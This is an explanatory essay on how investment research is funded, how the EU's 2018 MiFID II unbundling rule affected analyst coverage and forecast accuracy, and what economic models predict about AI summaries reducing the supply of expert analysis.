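# AI summaries of paid expert analysis and the quality of public information

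## How investment research is produced, paid for and spread

Investment research is analysis of companies, industries and economies that helps investors decide what to buy and sell. It is expensive to produce but cheap to copy or condense. For decades, brokers rarely charged for it separately. They gave it to clients and recovered the cost through trading commissions. The European Union broke up this arrangement on 3 January 2018 with the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), and economists have been measuring the effects since. Their results are relevant to AI summaries of research. A language model can condense an expert's report in seconds, and if enough readers use the summary instead of the original, whoever pays for the originals may stop. How well the European experience predicts the effects of AI summaries depends on how the unusual market for research works.

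### The work behind one report

The sell-side of the financial industry consists of banks and brokers that offer trading and research. Their customers, including asset managers, pension funds and hedge funds, make up the buy-side. Both sides employ analysts, but sell-side analysts publish research on companies for outside investors, while buy-side analysts' work stays private to their firms. According to Risk Control Limited's *The impact of MiFID II on SME and fixed income investment research* (2020), a study for the European Commission, brokers produce the large majority of research on individual companies. This research takes large teams of specialists, which few firms can support without other income. Independent research firms, which sell analysis and usually do no trading, mostly do not produce it.

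Analysts at brokers draw on their knowledge of an industry and on private conversations with company managers. *Inside the Black Box of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (Brown, Call and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 365 analysts, who rated private communication with management as more useful than their own primary research or the company's latest annual and quarterly filings. They rated industry knowledge the most important input, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. American law forbids companies to pass material secrets to favoured analysts, so these conversations should supply context more than news. Analysts also have a motive to promote their access to managers, because clients cannot get it from a filing. One analyst told the researchers that money managers' ears were "just straight up" at the mention of half an hour with senior management, as the columnist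 Jason Zweig recounts in *Stock Analysts Tell All*.

The analyst puts what she has learned into a financial model, usually a spreadsheet that turns assumptions about sales and costs into a forecast of profit. Suppose the pump maker sold €400 million of pumps last year. She expects sales to grow by 5%, to €420 million, and expects 10% of that, €42 million, to remain after operating costs. Interest takes €2 million and tax takes a quarter of the rest, which leaves €30 million. With 20 million shares, that is €1.50 per share. Similar companies trade at 16 times their earnings, which would make the share worth €24. It trades at €20, so she recommends buying it.

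The arithmetic is simple. The analyst's judgement is in the 5%, the 10% and the choice of comparable companies. If she formed those views from a factory visit that nobody else made, the report contains original analysis, meaning facts or judgement not already in circulation. A report that repeats the company's own guidance in a new layout contains none, though it may look much the same.

Analyst coverage is the number of sell-side analysts who publish forecasts on a company. In *Research unbundling and market liquidity*, Fu, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023) count every analyst who contributed at least one earnings-per-share forecast in a fiscal year to I/B/E/S, a commercial database of such forecasts. Before the 2018 rule, coverage averaged 9.1 analysts per company on the London Stock Exchange's Main Market and about 1.5 on AIM, the exchange's lightly regulated market for smaller companies.

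The consensus forecast is the average of the published forecasts. If our analyst expects the pump maker to earn €1.50 per share and four others expect €1.45, €1.40, €1.35 and €1.30, the consensus is €1.40. When the company reports €1.46, the consensus was wrong by 6 cents and our analyst by 4. Economists use such errors to judge whether research has become better or worse.

### One commission for two services

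Until 2018 most European fund managers paid for research through bundled payment, a single trading commission that covered both the trade and the research. Suppose a manager buys €10 million of shares through a broker and pays a 0.15% commission, or €15,000, when the trade alone would have cost €5,000. The other €10,000 pays for research, though no invoice shows it. The money comes out of the fund, so the savers who own the fund pay for the research, and the manager's own fee is not reduced.

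Brokers began bundling research and other free extras with trading in the 1960s and 1970s, when fixed commission rates kept them from competing on price. Bundling continued after the fixed rates ended, as the economics consultancy Oxera explains in *Unbundling*. Fund management firms often decided afterwards which brokers had earned the money, using a "broker vote" in which their individual fund managers scored the service they had received. Some firms divided the accumulated commission by the number of votes, so a vote for the same service was worth more after a half-year of heavy trading than after a quiet one. Many voters did not know what their vote was worth.

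Savers could not see what they were paying. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, estimated in its *Discussion on the use of dealing commission regime* (2014) that British managers paid brokers about £3 billion a year in commissions, around £1.5 billion of it for research. The annual management charge, which savers tend to focus on, did not include these commissions. Managers disclosed how commissions were split between trading and research, but the FCA thought the split was often arbitrary, and investors rarely challenged it. Managers also had little reason to economise, because they did not have to buy this research with their own money. At 11 of the 17 managers the FCA examined, research payments still rose and fell with the volume of trading.

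Regulators also suspected brokers of producing too much research. Many managers told the FCA that they either did not read brokers' "maintenance" research, the routine updates on companies already under coverage, or got little from it. According to Markets Media's *Taming Research Overload* (2016), the research distributor Street Contxt said that institutional clients never opened 78% of the formal research they received. Street Contxt's business depended on the overload, so the figure deserves some caution, though it is consistent with what the managers told the FCA.

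Brokers defended broad coverage by comparing it to a library. They argued that managers could consult it on unfamiliar sectors without hiring anyone, that small managers benefited from research financed mostly by large ones, and that steady coverage kept people trading the shares of small companies. The FCA was unpersuaded. It asked why anyone would need such a library from more than one or two brokers, and noted that most large brokers already expected clients to spend at least £50,000 to £100,000 a year in commissions for access to their written reports. Analysts' time went to clients who paid more. This is a fair answer to the argument about small managers, but a weaker one to the argument about small companies. Oxera thought that the surplus had probably consisted of low-quality research on large companies, while small companies had too little research to begin with. If so, a fall in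 spending could remove either waste or analysis that was already scarce.

### What the 2018 rule required

MiFID II put an end to bundled payment through its restrictions on inducements, the benefits that might sway a manager's choice of broker. The detail is in the chapter on *Inducements* in a 2017 directive that supplements the main law. A manager could accept research from a broker or another outside firm only in return for one of two kinds of payment:

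- money from the manager's own resources; or
- money from a research payment account, which the manager filled by charging clients a specific research fee.

A manager using the account had to set a research budget, tell clients in advance how large it was and how much they would pay, assess the quality of the research regularly, and return any surplus or deduct it from the next period's charge. The research charge could not depend on the volume or value of trades, and the account could not fund the manager's in-house research. Brokers had to charge separately for carrying out trades, and that charge could reflect only the cost of doing so. The industry calls this separate pricing of research and trading unbundling.

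Most managers skipped the account and paid for research themselves. The CFA Institute surveyed its European members in December 2018. *MiFID II* (2019) reports that the share whose firms bore the cost ranged from 65% at the smallest firms to 84% at the largest. Only 4% of the members approached replied, but the FCA found the same in its review of 40 firms, *Implementing MiFID II*, and Risk Control Limited found it for almost all large asset managers. Big clients expected their managers to pay, and the accounts were a nuisance to run.

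This choice meant that research, which savers had paid for without seeing the cost, now reduced managers' profits. Managers cut their research spending, and economists have measured the effects on coverage and accuracy. The EU has since loosened the rule, and Britain again allows joint payments for research and trading under certain conditions, as the law firm Ropes & Gray describes in *FCA extends investment research payment optionality to fund managers*.

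### How paid research reaches people who did not pay

Even when only a broker's clients can read the report on the pump maker, it affects other people, mainly through the share price. Clients who find the analyst convincing buy shares, and the price rises from €20 to, say, €21.50. Anyone who trades afterwards does so at a price that reflects part of her work. Economists call a market price-efficient when prices quickly and fully reflect what can be known about a company. Published research can also improve liquidity, the ease with which investors can trade a share without moving its price. Dealers who fear that the other party knows more than they do protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, and widely read research reduces that difference in knowledge.

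The consensus forecast reaches more people than the reports behind it. Data companies collect analysts' estimates and publish the average, which newspapers use when they write that a company "beat expectations". In 2018 some brokers worried that letting their analysts contribute would amount to handing out free research. The FCA told them it would not, because every client of a data platform may see the forecast and the broker's name. An asset manager who wants the report itself, or a conversation with the analyst, will probably have to pay. Fang, Hope and colleagues (2020) note in *The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms* that the data company I/B/E/S removed UBS's individual estimates from its detailed history in 2018 and tied the decision to MiFID II, but continued to include UBS's numbers in the average.

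The press also spreads analysts' opinions. Reporters quote analysts, and occasionally one analyst's opinion becomes the story, as when Meredith Whitney downgraded the American bank Citigroup on 1 November 2007. The CFA Institute cites her as a case in which investors clearly cared about a recommendation, but notes that professional money managers seldom put much faith in analysts' stock picks and value their industry knowledge more. That suggests the press passes on the part of analysts' work that paying clients value least.

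### Three uses of AI

The trade publication PYMNTS, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker's 2 a.m. Shift* (2026), describes financial AI as a stack that includes data, workflow software and proprietary content. Broker research is part of the proprietary content, and AI can use it or bypass it, with quite different consequences for the people who write it.

An asset manager can run a language model over the reports it has licensed. This is AI summarisation, since the model condenses an expert's text or answers from it so that the reader need not read it, but the expert's employer has already been paid. If clients do leave most reports unopened, a model might make use of work that would otherwise go unread. The broker could lose subscriptions at renewal if the manager finds that five produce much the same summary as fifteen.

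A public chatbot or search engine can summarize expert work for anyone who asks. It may draw on a newspaper's account of the pump report, a specialist's free newsletter, or paid text that has leaked or that the publisher has licensed. The reader may pay the expert nothing and never visit the page where the work appeared, so the expert loses any subscription or advertising revenue a visit might have brought.

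A model can also write its own analysis from company filings. This competes with analysts' work rather than summarising it, because it uses no expert's text. It could provide some analysis of small companies that no broker covers. However, it relies on filings, which analysts in the survey by Brown and colleagues ranked below conversation with management. Every investor already has these documents, so whether the analysis adds anything original depends on what the model does with them.

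MiFID II changed what professional clients paid for research. It is therefore closer to the case of the asset manager with a licensed model than to that of the public chatbot, since most of the chatbot's users were never the brokers' customers.

### Measuring what a rule did

Coverage of European companies fell after 2018, but it had been drifting down for years before that. A plain comparison of before and after would blame the rule for the drift as well. Most studies of MiFID II deal with this through difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group that the rule affected with the change in a group that it did not. With invented numbers for average analyst coverage:

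- European companies: 10.0 analysts before, 8.5 after, a change of −1.5.
- American companies: 12.0 analysts before, 11.5 after, a change of −0.5.

The estimated effect of the rule is −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1.0, or one analyst lost per company. This assumes that without the rule, European coverage would have followed the American trend and fallen by half an analyst anyway. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers make it more plausible by checking that the groups moved together beforehand, or by matching each European company with a similar one elsewhere, as Fang and colleagues do with North American companies.

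The comparison group must also be unaffected by the rule, which is hard to guarantee in a global industry. Fang and colleagues mention that Capital Group, a very large American asset manager, said it would absorb the cost of outside research across its worldwide business. If managers like that cut their research spending everywhere, American coverage falls too, the gap between the groups shrinks, and the method understates the rule's effect. Fu and colleagues compare London's Main Market with AIM, but the rule covered research on both. A difference between those markets is evidence that unbundling affected one more than the other, but it doesn't show the size of the total effect.

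## Why analysis that is easy to copy may not be produced

People can use the pump analyst's work without paying her, by learning from the share price or from a copy of her report. This gave economists reason to worry about the supply of research long before anyone measured the effects of the 2018 rule. Theorists first studied what people can learn from the share price.

### If prices revealed everything

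Suppose the analyst is right that the pump maker's shares are worth €24 when they trade at €20, and that the price jumps to €24 as soon as her first client starts to buy. A manager who has never paid for research can then learn as much from the price as her clients learned from the report, so the clients have gained nothing by paying for it. Each of them reasons that the price will be right anyway, and cancels. But once they have all cancelled, the price stays at €20, and anyone who pays for the report can buy shares for €4 less than they are worth. Subscribing is then profitable again, so neither situation can last.

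In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz concluded from a model that when information is costly, prices can reflect only part of it, because otherwise nobody would earn back the cost of gathering it.

Their model has a safe asset and a risky one, such as the pump maker's shares. The risky asset pays

u = θ + ε

Here θ is the part of the return that research can reveal, such as the state of the company's order book, and any investor can learn it by paying a cost c. ε is the part nobody can know in advance, such as the effect of a fire at the factory. Investors who do not pay try to infer θ from the price, because they know from experience that the two tend to rise together. But the price also depends on the number of shares on offer, which they cannot see and which changes when, for instance, a pension fund needs cash. A high price might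 therefore mean good news or a shortage of sellers. This noise hides some of what the paying investors know, so they can make enough from trading to recover c.

While few investors pay, the price reveals little about θ and paying is profitable, so more of them do it. As more pay, the price follows θ more closely and less remains to gain. The process stops when paying and not paying leave an investor equally well off. At that point

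e^(2ac) − 1 = n × (1 − I)

where:

- a is the investors' risk aversion, meaning how much they dislike uncertainty about their wealth;
- c is the cost of learning θ;
- n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, so that n = 1 means research can reveal half of what makes the return vary; and
- I is the informativeness of the price, the squared correlation between the price and θ. At 0 the price is useless as a guide to θ, and at 1 it is as good as the research itself.

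The left-hand side grows with the cost of research. The right-hand side measures what the price leaves investors to learn. Rearranging gives

I = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

When n = 1 and ac = 0.05, e^0.10 is about 1.105 and I is about 0.89. If ac rises to 0.10, e^0.20 is about 1.221 and I falls to about 0.78. The formula holds as long as some investors pay and others do not. With n = 1, nobody pays once ac passes about 0.35, so the price carries no information about θ.

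The amount of noise does not appear in the formula because its two effects cancel exactly in this model. More noise makes the price a worse guide, but it also makes research more profitable, so more investors pay for it. Without any noise, though, the pump maker's puzzle returns, and Grossman and Stiglitz prove that the market has no equilibrium if research is cheap enough for the first buyer to want it.

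Later papers describe conditions under which informative prices need not discourage research. *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Vives, 2014) shows that investors still have a reason to gather information, even without noise, if the asset is worth sufficiently different amounts to different people. This probably applies less to shares than to other assets, since the pump maker's profits are the same whoever owns it. In *Differential Access to Price Information in Financial Markets* (Easley, O'Hara and Yang, 2016), some traders must pay an exchange to see current prices. Price data and research are then complements, so traders do less research when price data is expensive. Cheap access to one kind of information can therefore raise demand for another, although the two are substitutes in the usual setting, where everyone sees the price.

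### Who receives the cost of information

If an AI summary halves the cost of learning what the analyst knows, so that ac falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the informativeness of prices, I, rises from 0.78 to 0.89. In this model, summaries are good for markets. But the model assumes that the analyst's information, θ, is available to anyone who pays c, regardless of who receives the payment. That is reasonable if c is the investor's own time, but the price of a broker's report is also the analyst's income.

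The same equations show what happens to that income. Suppose that at ac = 0.10 the amount of noise is such that 30% of investors buy the research. With n = 1 and the noise unchanged, other prices for the research give these results:

| Cost of research (ac) | Informativeness of the price | Investors who pay | Total spending on research (ac = 0.10 is 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.51 | 16% | 108 |
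| 0.10 | 0.78 | 30% | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 47% | 78 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 78% | 52 |

Halving the price brings in many new readers but does not double the readership, so total spending falls by more than a fifth. This case is favourable to the analyst because every reader still pays her, whereas people who get her conclusions from a chatbot may pay her nothing.

Suppose the pump research costs €300,000 a year to produce and 60 clients pay €6,000 each. Income is €360,000, which leaves €60,000. If a quarter of the clients decide that an AI summary is good enough and cancel, the remaining 45 bring in €270,000. The research still costs €300,000, because a factory visit costs the same however many people read about it. The report ends unless the 45 clients pay €6,667 each, an increase of 11%. If five of them refuse, the other 40 must pay €7,500. At the original price, the broker can lose at most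 ten clients before it makes a loss.

Each client is right to think that its own decision makes no difference, because a single cancellation only takes the broker's income from €360,000 to €354,000 and the report carries on. In Grossman and Stiglitz's market without noise, each paying investor likewise assumes that its own decision to stop paying for information won't change the price. The result can still be bad for everyone. Suppose each client would pay up to €6,500 rather than go without the research. The report is then worth €390,000 to the 60 of them, far more than it costs. But the 45 who still subscribe would pay at most €292,500, which doesn't cover the cost, so the report closes and the 15 who cancelled have nothing left to summarise.

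AI might also keep the report in business. If the analyst used it to cut her costs from €300,000 to €260,000, 45 clients at the old price would be enough. The broker could instead save the money by cancelling the factory visits. The report would then survive and look much the same, but it would contain less that its readers could not find elsewhere. In Grossman and Stiglitz's terms, n would fall. Suppose the summary halves ac from 0.10 to 0.05, as before, but the thinner research halves n from 1 to 0.5 while the total variation in returns stays the same. Before the summary, research could reveal half of that variation and the price reflected 78% of that half, or 39% of the total. Afterwards, research is cheaper for every reader but can reveal only a third of the variation, and the price reflects 79% of that third, or 26% of the total.

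### How trading paid for reports nobody ordered

Before 2018, the broker would have lost little if those 15 clients had read a summary instead, because they paid for research through their commissions for as long as they traded with it. At the earlier example's rate of €10,000 for research on a €10 million trade, the broker could cover the €300,000 with €300 million of trades a year, or €5 million from each of its 60 clients. A client could send its orders to another broker, but it had little to gain because savers paid the commissions.

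Bundled payment solved the problem of copying by removing the link between payment and reading, but it also removed the test of whether anyone wanted the report. Suppose it would cost a twelfth broker €300,000 to cover the pump maker, and clients would pay a total of €40,000 for its views if billed separately. The broker would not produce the report if it had to sell it separately, but it might under bundled payment if the report helped to attract enough orders. Studies of what analysts did after 2018 provide evidence on how much of the research that disappeared was worth less to clients than it cost to produce.

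News had a similar arrangement, which Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) call a "peculiar, but workable" solution in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*. Newspapers gathered news to attract readers and sold the readers' attention to advertisers, until search engines and social media took much of that attention. Advertising and trading commissions both let a producer give away something easy to copy and earn money on something else. Both fail when that other income goes elsewhere or when a regulator separates the two, as in Europe in 2018. Commissions also disappear when trading does, and Grossman and Stiglitz show that when information is so cheap that nearly everyone has it, investors hold similar beliefs and have little reason to trade.

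Even without bundling, there was reason to expect too much research. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet note that people often spend money on information only to have it before others do. When the analyst's client buys shares at €20 that are worth €24, the client's gain is the seller's loss. Society benefits only to the extent that a more accurate price guides someone's decisions, such as the pump maker's decision whether to raise money for a new factory. Copying leads to too little research and the race to be first leads to too much, and theory does not show which effect is larger for a given company. The race is probably the bigger problem for a large company with thirty analysts, and copying for a small one with a single analyst.

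### Models of AI that takes readers away

Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that his paper with Màxim Ventura-Bolet, a doctoral student at Columbia University, extends the Grossman–Stiglitz argument to AI. In *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms"*, Li (2025) says the paper's central contrast is between gains in passing on information and losses in producing it.

In the model, producers such as newspapers add to a stock of public information that goes stale at a constant rate. They earn money only when people visit them. AI raises both γ, the ease of processing and passing on information, and λ, the share of reading time spent with an intermediary instead of with producers. The amount of new information depends on (1 − λ) multiplied by the value of new information and divided by its cost.

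A rise in γ can help or harm. It cuts the cost of producing new information, but it also cuts the reward for being first with it, since everyone else finds out sooner. A rise in λ always reduces the supply. With the numbers used to draw the paper's figures, which are illustrations and not estimates, the stock of information settles at about 6.2 units when λ is 20%, about 5.0 at 40% and about 3.5 at 50%. Just beyond 50%, new information no longer replaces what goes stale, and the stock falls to zero. The paper's term for this is an information collapse. It happens suddenly because producers build on existing information, so a smaller stock makes new work harder to do.

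If λ stays at 20% and γ rises from 1 to 1.4, as in another of the paper's figures, the stock of information falls from 6.2 to about 5.2 units. But if the information people can use equals γ times the stock, as the paper assumes, it rises from 6.2 to about 7.3. With these numbers, better processing makes readers better off even though producers supply less. The gain disappears only if the same technology also raises λ to about 43%. In these examples, almost all the harm comes from readers who stop visiting rather than from the technology's efficiency.

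Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet think that AI's mistakes have so far slowed this down, because people who cannot trust a summary go back to the original. As summaries improve, λ should rise. Summaries only need to be good enough that readers stop checking them, even if the AI is no better than the experts.

Their pessimism depends on several assumptions that fit broker research unevenly:

- Producers have no subscribers and earn only from visits. Brokers sell to a limited number of professional clients, who may want a conversation with the analyst as well as her text. Diverting a broker's readers is therefore harder, but the break-even example shows that a broker with high fixed costs does not need to lose many.
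- Information goes stale. This suits research on companies very well, since a profit forecast is of little use once the company has reported. If the rate of decay in the illustration were half as fast, the collapse would come when λ reached about 75% instead of 50%.
- AI companies take λ as they find it and pay producers nothing. The authors point out that a single dominant AI company would have a reason to hold back, because it needs producers to survive, while competing companies might not.

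In the paper's model, producers can also publish falsehoods, which cost less to produce than the truth. With the values used for the paper's figures, 56% of new information is false if half of readers can tell the difference and a falsehood costs 40% as much as the truth. If four-fifths of readers can tell, falsehoods are profitable only when they cost less than a fifth as much as the truth. Fund managers who read research for a living are probably closer to the second case than the general public is. In a 2026 interview, Ethosfera's *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*, Stiglitz places society as a whole in the mixed state, with "lots of good information, but also a lot of garbage".

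Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at production costs. They assume that AI can replace skilled people in producing poor content but can only assist them in producing good content. As AI gets cheaper, the cost of poor content therefore falls faster than the cost of good content, and more poor content appears. Welfare falls in their model for three reasons that would also apply to a market full of imitation research. Producers of poor content do not bear the harm it does, the platform that distributes it profits from attention regardless of the content's quality, and readers check too little because each reader's checking benefits everyone else.

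Nearly all of this follows from the assumption about what AI can replace. If a model can write a sound analysis of the pump maker's filings without help, then cheaper AI also cuts the cost of good work, and the result weakens or reverses. The assumption is more likely to hold for the parts of an analyst's job that need access to people, such as conversations with managers, which analysts rate above company filings.

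### Knowledge that nobody sells

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) starts with people who learn for their own purposes. An investor needs general knowledge, such as how shares differ from government bonds and what might cause a recession. She also needs knowledge of her own situation, such as when she will want the money and how much she worries when prices fall. Studying gives her both. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a plain-language summary of the paper, uses much the same example.

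When a person studies, she learns about her own situation, which benefits only her, and adds to general knowledge, which benefits everyone but earns her nothing. If an AI agent gives her good personal advice, she sensibly studies less. When everyone does the same, general knowledge shrinks because old knowledge goes out of date. In the model, personal advice is worthless to someone without general knowledge, so a more accurate AI can leave people worse off in the long run, even though each of them was right to use it. Welfare first rises with the AI's accuracy and then falls.

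Whether general knowledge shrinks or vanishes depends on how strongly people's effort responds to a smaller reward. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third. If a small stock of general knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to about a quarter. At an elasticity of 4, the effort people make also falls to a quarter, which is about enough to maintain the stock. At an elasticity of 6, it falls to an eighth, so the stock shrinks again. Above 4, a community that starts with too little knowledge loses all of it, and a sufficiently accurate AI causes this from any starting point. Below 4, knowledge falls as AI improves but does not collapse at any given level of accuracy.

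In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the harmful AI gives personal advice. Technology that pools what people have learned and passes it on always improves welfare in the model, because people produce that knowledge as a by-product of their own learning and lose nothing when it spreads. A summary of the pump report looks much more like this pooling technology, but whether summaries do harm depends on why the original exists. Brokers produce research to sell it, so spreading it can end the sales, and Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model is the better guide. The closest match in finance for Acemoglu and colleagues' learners is the buy-side analyst who follows an AI agent's recommendations for her own fund and stops doing the reading that taught her how companies work.

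The model's results depend on several assumptions. If AI can generate some new knowledge on its own, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but it still falls as personal advice improves. If the same AI also becomes much better at pooling what people know, the loss can shrink or disappear, depending on how fast the pooling improves. General knowledge is also less fragile if even a little effort adds a good deal to it.

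*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, gives a reason to be less confident about pooling. It studies an AI that learns from people's beliefs and in turn influences them. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves people's eventual beliefs. Specialised systems that draw on local or topic-specific data improve learning, and replacing them with one general system makes people worse informed about at least one topic. A chatbot that summarises every industry would be closer to the general system than a tool that covers only engineering companies.

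In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins objects to a different part of the knowledge-collapse model. She points out that each generation in the model consists of identical people who learn, decide and disappear, leaving no older members to teach the young. She argues that adding older members would change the conclusions about stability. Her objection is a good one for investment research, where senior analysts train juniors and people's knowledge of an industry can outlast a few bad years. It is weaker if brokers respond to falling income by dismissing senior analysts, who are the most expensive.

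The elasticity remains the hardest part to judge, because the paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate it. For professional analysts, the comparable question is how much less research brokers produce when clients pay less for it. The 2018 rule cut those payments on a known date.

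## What the 2018 rule did to analysts and their forecasts

When fund managers had to buy research with their own money, they bought less of it. The FCA reviewed 40 buy-side firms between July 2018 and March 2019 and found that they had cut their budgets for outside equity research by around 20% to 30%. A survey by the consultancy Greenwich Associates, cited in the 2019 draft of Fang and colleagues' paper, put the cut among European managers at 20%, or $300 million, between 2017 and 2018.

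The FCA concluded that most of the savings reflected efficiency. Managers were buying research more selectively and holding fewer, more focused meetings with analysts, while competition pushed down the price of written reports. The FCA estimated that investors in the sample's British-managed equity portfolios saved about £70 million in the first half of 2018. The managers told the FCA that they still got the research they needed, but a manager that pays for research out of its own profits has a reason to say that the cheaper package is good enough.

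Independent research firms complained to the FCA that large banks were keeping research prices too low by subsidising their research from other businesses. If the firms were right, the banks absorbed part of the lost income, at least for a time, and the amount of research would have fallen by less than the income from it. Three teams of economists have measured how much the amount of research fell.

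### Fewer analysts per company

Guo and Mota (2021), in *Should information be sold separately?*, compared public companies in the EU and the US from 2014 to 2018. Analyst coverage of the EU companies fell by 7.67%, and forecast errors fell by 18.02%. Large companies lost 10.74% of their coverage, while small and medium-sized companies kept almost all of theirs. Guo and Mota gave these figures in IR Impact's *How Mifid II has increased competition and improved research quality* before the paper came out, and the journal version reaches the same conclusions.

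Columbia Business School's *Unbundling of Analyst Research* (2020) attributes the rule's effects to competition. Managers who pay for research themselves are choosier, so analysts have to be better to keep their clients. Large companies lose the most coverage because they had so many analysts that the last few added little.

Lang, Pinto and Sul (2019), in *MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research*, studied quarterly earnings forecasts in 25 European countries from 2015 to 2018, with American companies as the comparison group. They left out Britain, where quarterly forecasts are rare and a system for splitting commissions between research and trading had existed since 2006. The number of analysts making quarterly forecasts fell by about 10% relative to the US, and by about 15% at companies that had at least one such analyst before the rule. Many European analysts publish only annual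 forecasts, and the average European company in the sample had 1.82 analysts making quarterly forecasts before the rule, so a 10% fall is less than a fifth of an analyst per company.

Medium-sized companies in this sample lost 25% of their coverage and large ones nearly 13%, while coverage of small ones did not fall significantly. Coverage also fell more at older companies, those with steadier share prices and those whose consensus forecasts had already been accurate. One more opinion is least likely to tell a manager anything new about such companies, which fits Guo and Mota's explanation.

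Fang and colleagues used annual data from 2015 to February 2019, covering 25,301 company-years, of which 11,136 were European and the rest American or Canadian. The average European company had 7.19 analysts before the rule, and they estimate that the rule reduced this by 0.44, or 6.12%. The loss was largest among the companies that mattered least to brokers, including small ones, which contradicts the other two studies.

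The most quoted figure from this research is that 334 European companies lost all their analysts in 2018. It comes from the 2019 draft by Fang and colleagues, and Institutional Investor's *Equity Analysts Stopped Covering Hundreds of European Companies After MiFID II* repeated it. In the version that the journal accepted a year later, which uses a smaller sample, the count is 238 out of about 3,140. Of the original 334 companies, 305 had only one analyst to begin with. That analyst's forecast was the consensus forecast, so it disappeared when the analyst stopped publishing.

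The estimated effect of the 2018 rule on a European company's chance of losing every analyst depends on the comparison group. The increase was 6 percentage points relative to all the North American companies, but only 1.2 points relative to those that Fang and colleagues matched for size, profitability and similar traits. The smaller increase is still statistically significant.

| Study | Companies compared | Period | Fall in coverage | Where coverage fell most | Forecast errors |
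|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Mota | EU against US | 2014–2018 | 7.67% | Large companies | Down 18.02% |
| Lang and colleagues, 2019 version | 25 European countries without Britain, against US | 2015–2018 | About 10% | Medium-sized and large companies | Lower for individual forecasts |
| Fang and colleagues, 2020 version | European Economic Area with Britain, against US and Canada | 2015 to February 2019 | 6.12% | Companies less important to brokers | Lower for individual forecasts |

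The FCA found no evidence of a material fall in coverage, but this does not necessarily contradict the three studies. Its count of forecasts concerned smaller British companies, and two of the studies also found little change at smaller companies. Otherwise it relied on what managers and companies reported, and a manager that could still find research on a large company would hardly notice that 18 analysts were covering it instead of 20.

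Coverage fell much less than budgets. If payments fell by 20% to 30% and coverage by 6% to 10%, coverage fell by 0.2% to 0.5% for each 1% cut in payments, far below the elasticity of 4 at which knowledge collapses in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the budgets are those of managers in the FCA's sample, the coverage figures are for companies across Europe, and an analyst can stay on the list of forecasters while doing less work. The comparison also covers only the first year, when banks may still have been subsidising research that they would later give up.

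### Better forecasts from fewer people

All three teams found that individual forecasts improved. Departures of the worst analysts could not explain this result, because Fang and colleagues found improvement in a sample limited to analysts who forecast the same company's earnings both before and after the rule.

Before 2018, the average European forecast in that sample missed the company's actual earnings per share by about 24%. A minority of very bad misses pulls this average up, since half of the forecasts in the full sample, which includes North America, missed by 5% or less. After the rule, the average European miss was about 23%. The improvement relative to North America was larger, at around 3 percentage points, so much of the estimated gain comes from North American forecasts not improving in the same way. A 1-point improvement on a 24% miss is less convincing evidence of a change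 in analysts' work than a reduction of a third would be. Whether the rule's true effect was 1 point or 3 depends on how well North American forecasts show what would have happened in Europe without it.

Lang and colleagues looked for signs of extra effort and found that, after the rule, European analysts forecast about 12% more items besides earnings, such as sales. The analysts also waited longer after a company's results before publishing a new forecast, which the researchers interpreted as time spent on analysis. Waiting could itself make forecasts more accurate, because results are easier to predict when they are closer, but both this study and that of Fang and colleagues adjust for how far ahead the analyst was forecasting.

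The studies disagree about whether analysts narrowed their focus. Lang and colleagues found that the number of companies each analyst covered fell relative to the US. In Fang and colleagues' raw European figures, the average rose from 12.7 companies per analyst to 14.0. That rise would make sense if brokers asked the remaining analysts to take over some of the companies that others had given up, but it carries less weight because it comes from a simple before-and-after comparison.

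Readers of newspapers see the consensus, and here the evidence is weaker. The 2019 draft by Fang and colleagues tested it directly and found no consistent change, either in the error of the consensus or in how widely analysts disagreed. The accepted version no longer includes this test. Individual forecasts can improve while the average of them does not, as the pump maker's five analysts show. They forecast earnings of €1.50, €1.45, €1.40, €1.35 and €1.30. Suppose that the analyst with the lowest forecast stops covering the company:

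| Actual earnings per share | Average individual error, five analysts | Average individual error, four analysts | Consensus error, five analysts | Consensus error, four analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1.46 | 7.6 cents | 5.5 cents | 6 cents | 3.5 cents |
| €1.40 | 6 cents | 5 cents | 0 cents | 2.5 cents |

In both cases the average analyst is now more accurate. The consensus improves in the first case but gets worse in the second, because the pessimist's error had been cancelling out an optimist's. Removing the least accurate forecasters therefore does not necessarily improve the consensus, which is the number the public uses.

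### Recommendations and the prices they move

The evidence conflicts on how the rule affected analysts' "buy", "hold" and "sell" ratings. In their 2019 draft, Fang and colleagues report that the share of "sell" and "hold" ratings on European companies rose after the rule. That would be welcome, since critics have long complained that brokers' research is too favourable. Lang and colleagues, however, found more "buy" and "strong buy" ratings, fewer "holds" and no significant increase in negative ratings.

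Lang and colleagues also found that analysts were more likely to lower their earnings forecasts, which makes it easier for a company to beat expectations. Earlier research suggests that managers like both habits, and that analysts who please managers get better access to them. The researchers therefore suspect that analysts were trying to please managers because clients will still pay for conversations with them.

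The two results might be compatible. Fang and colleagues measured the share of "sell" and "hold" ratings on each company every month, so their figure changes when an analyst leaves. Lang and colleagues compared each analyst's ratings with that analyst's earlier ones. If the more optimistic analysts left and those who stayed became more optimistic, both teams would be right. The 2019 draft reports that analysts who dropped companies had made more optimistic earnings forecasts than those who kept covering them. But the samples also differ, including in their treatment of Britain, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

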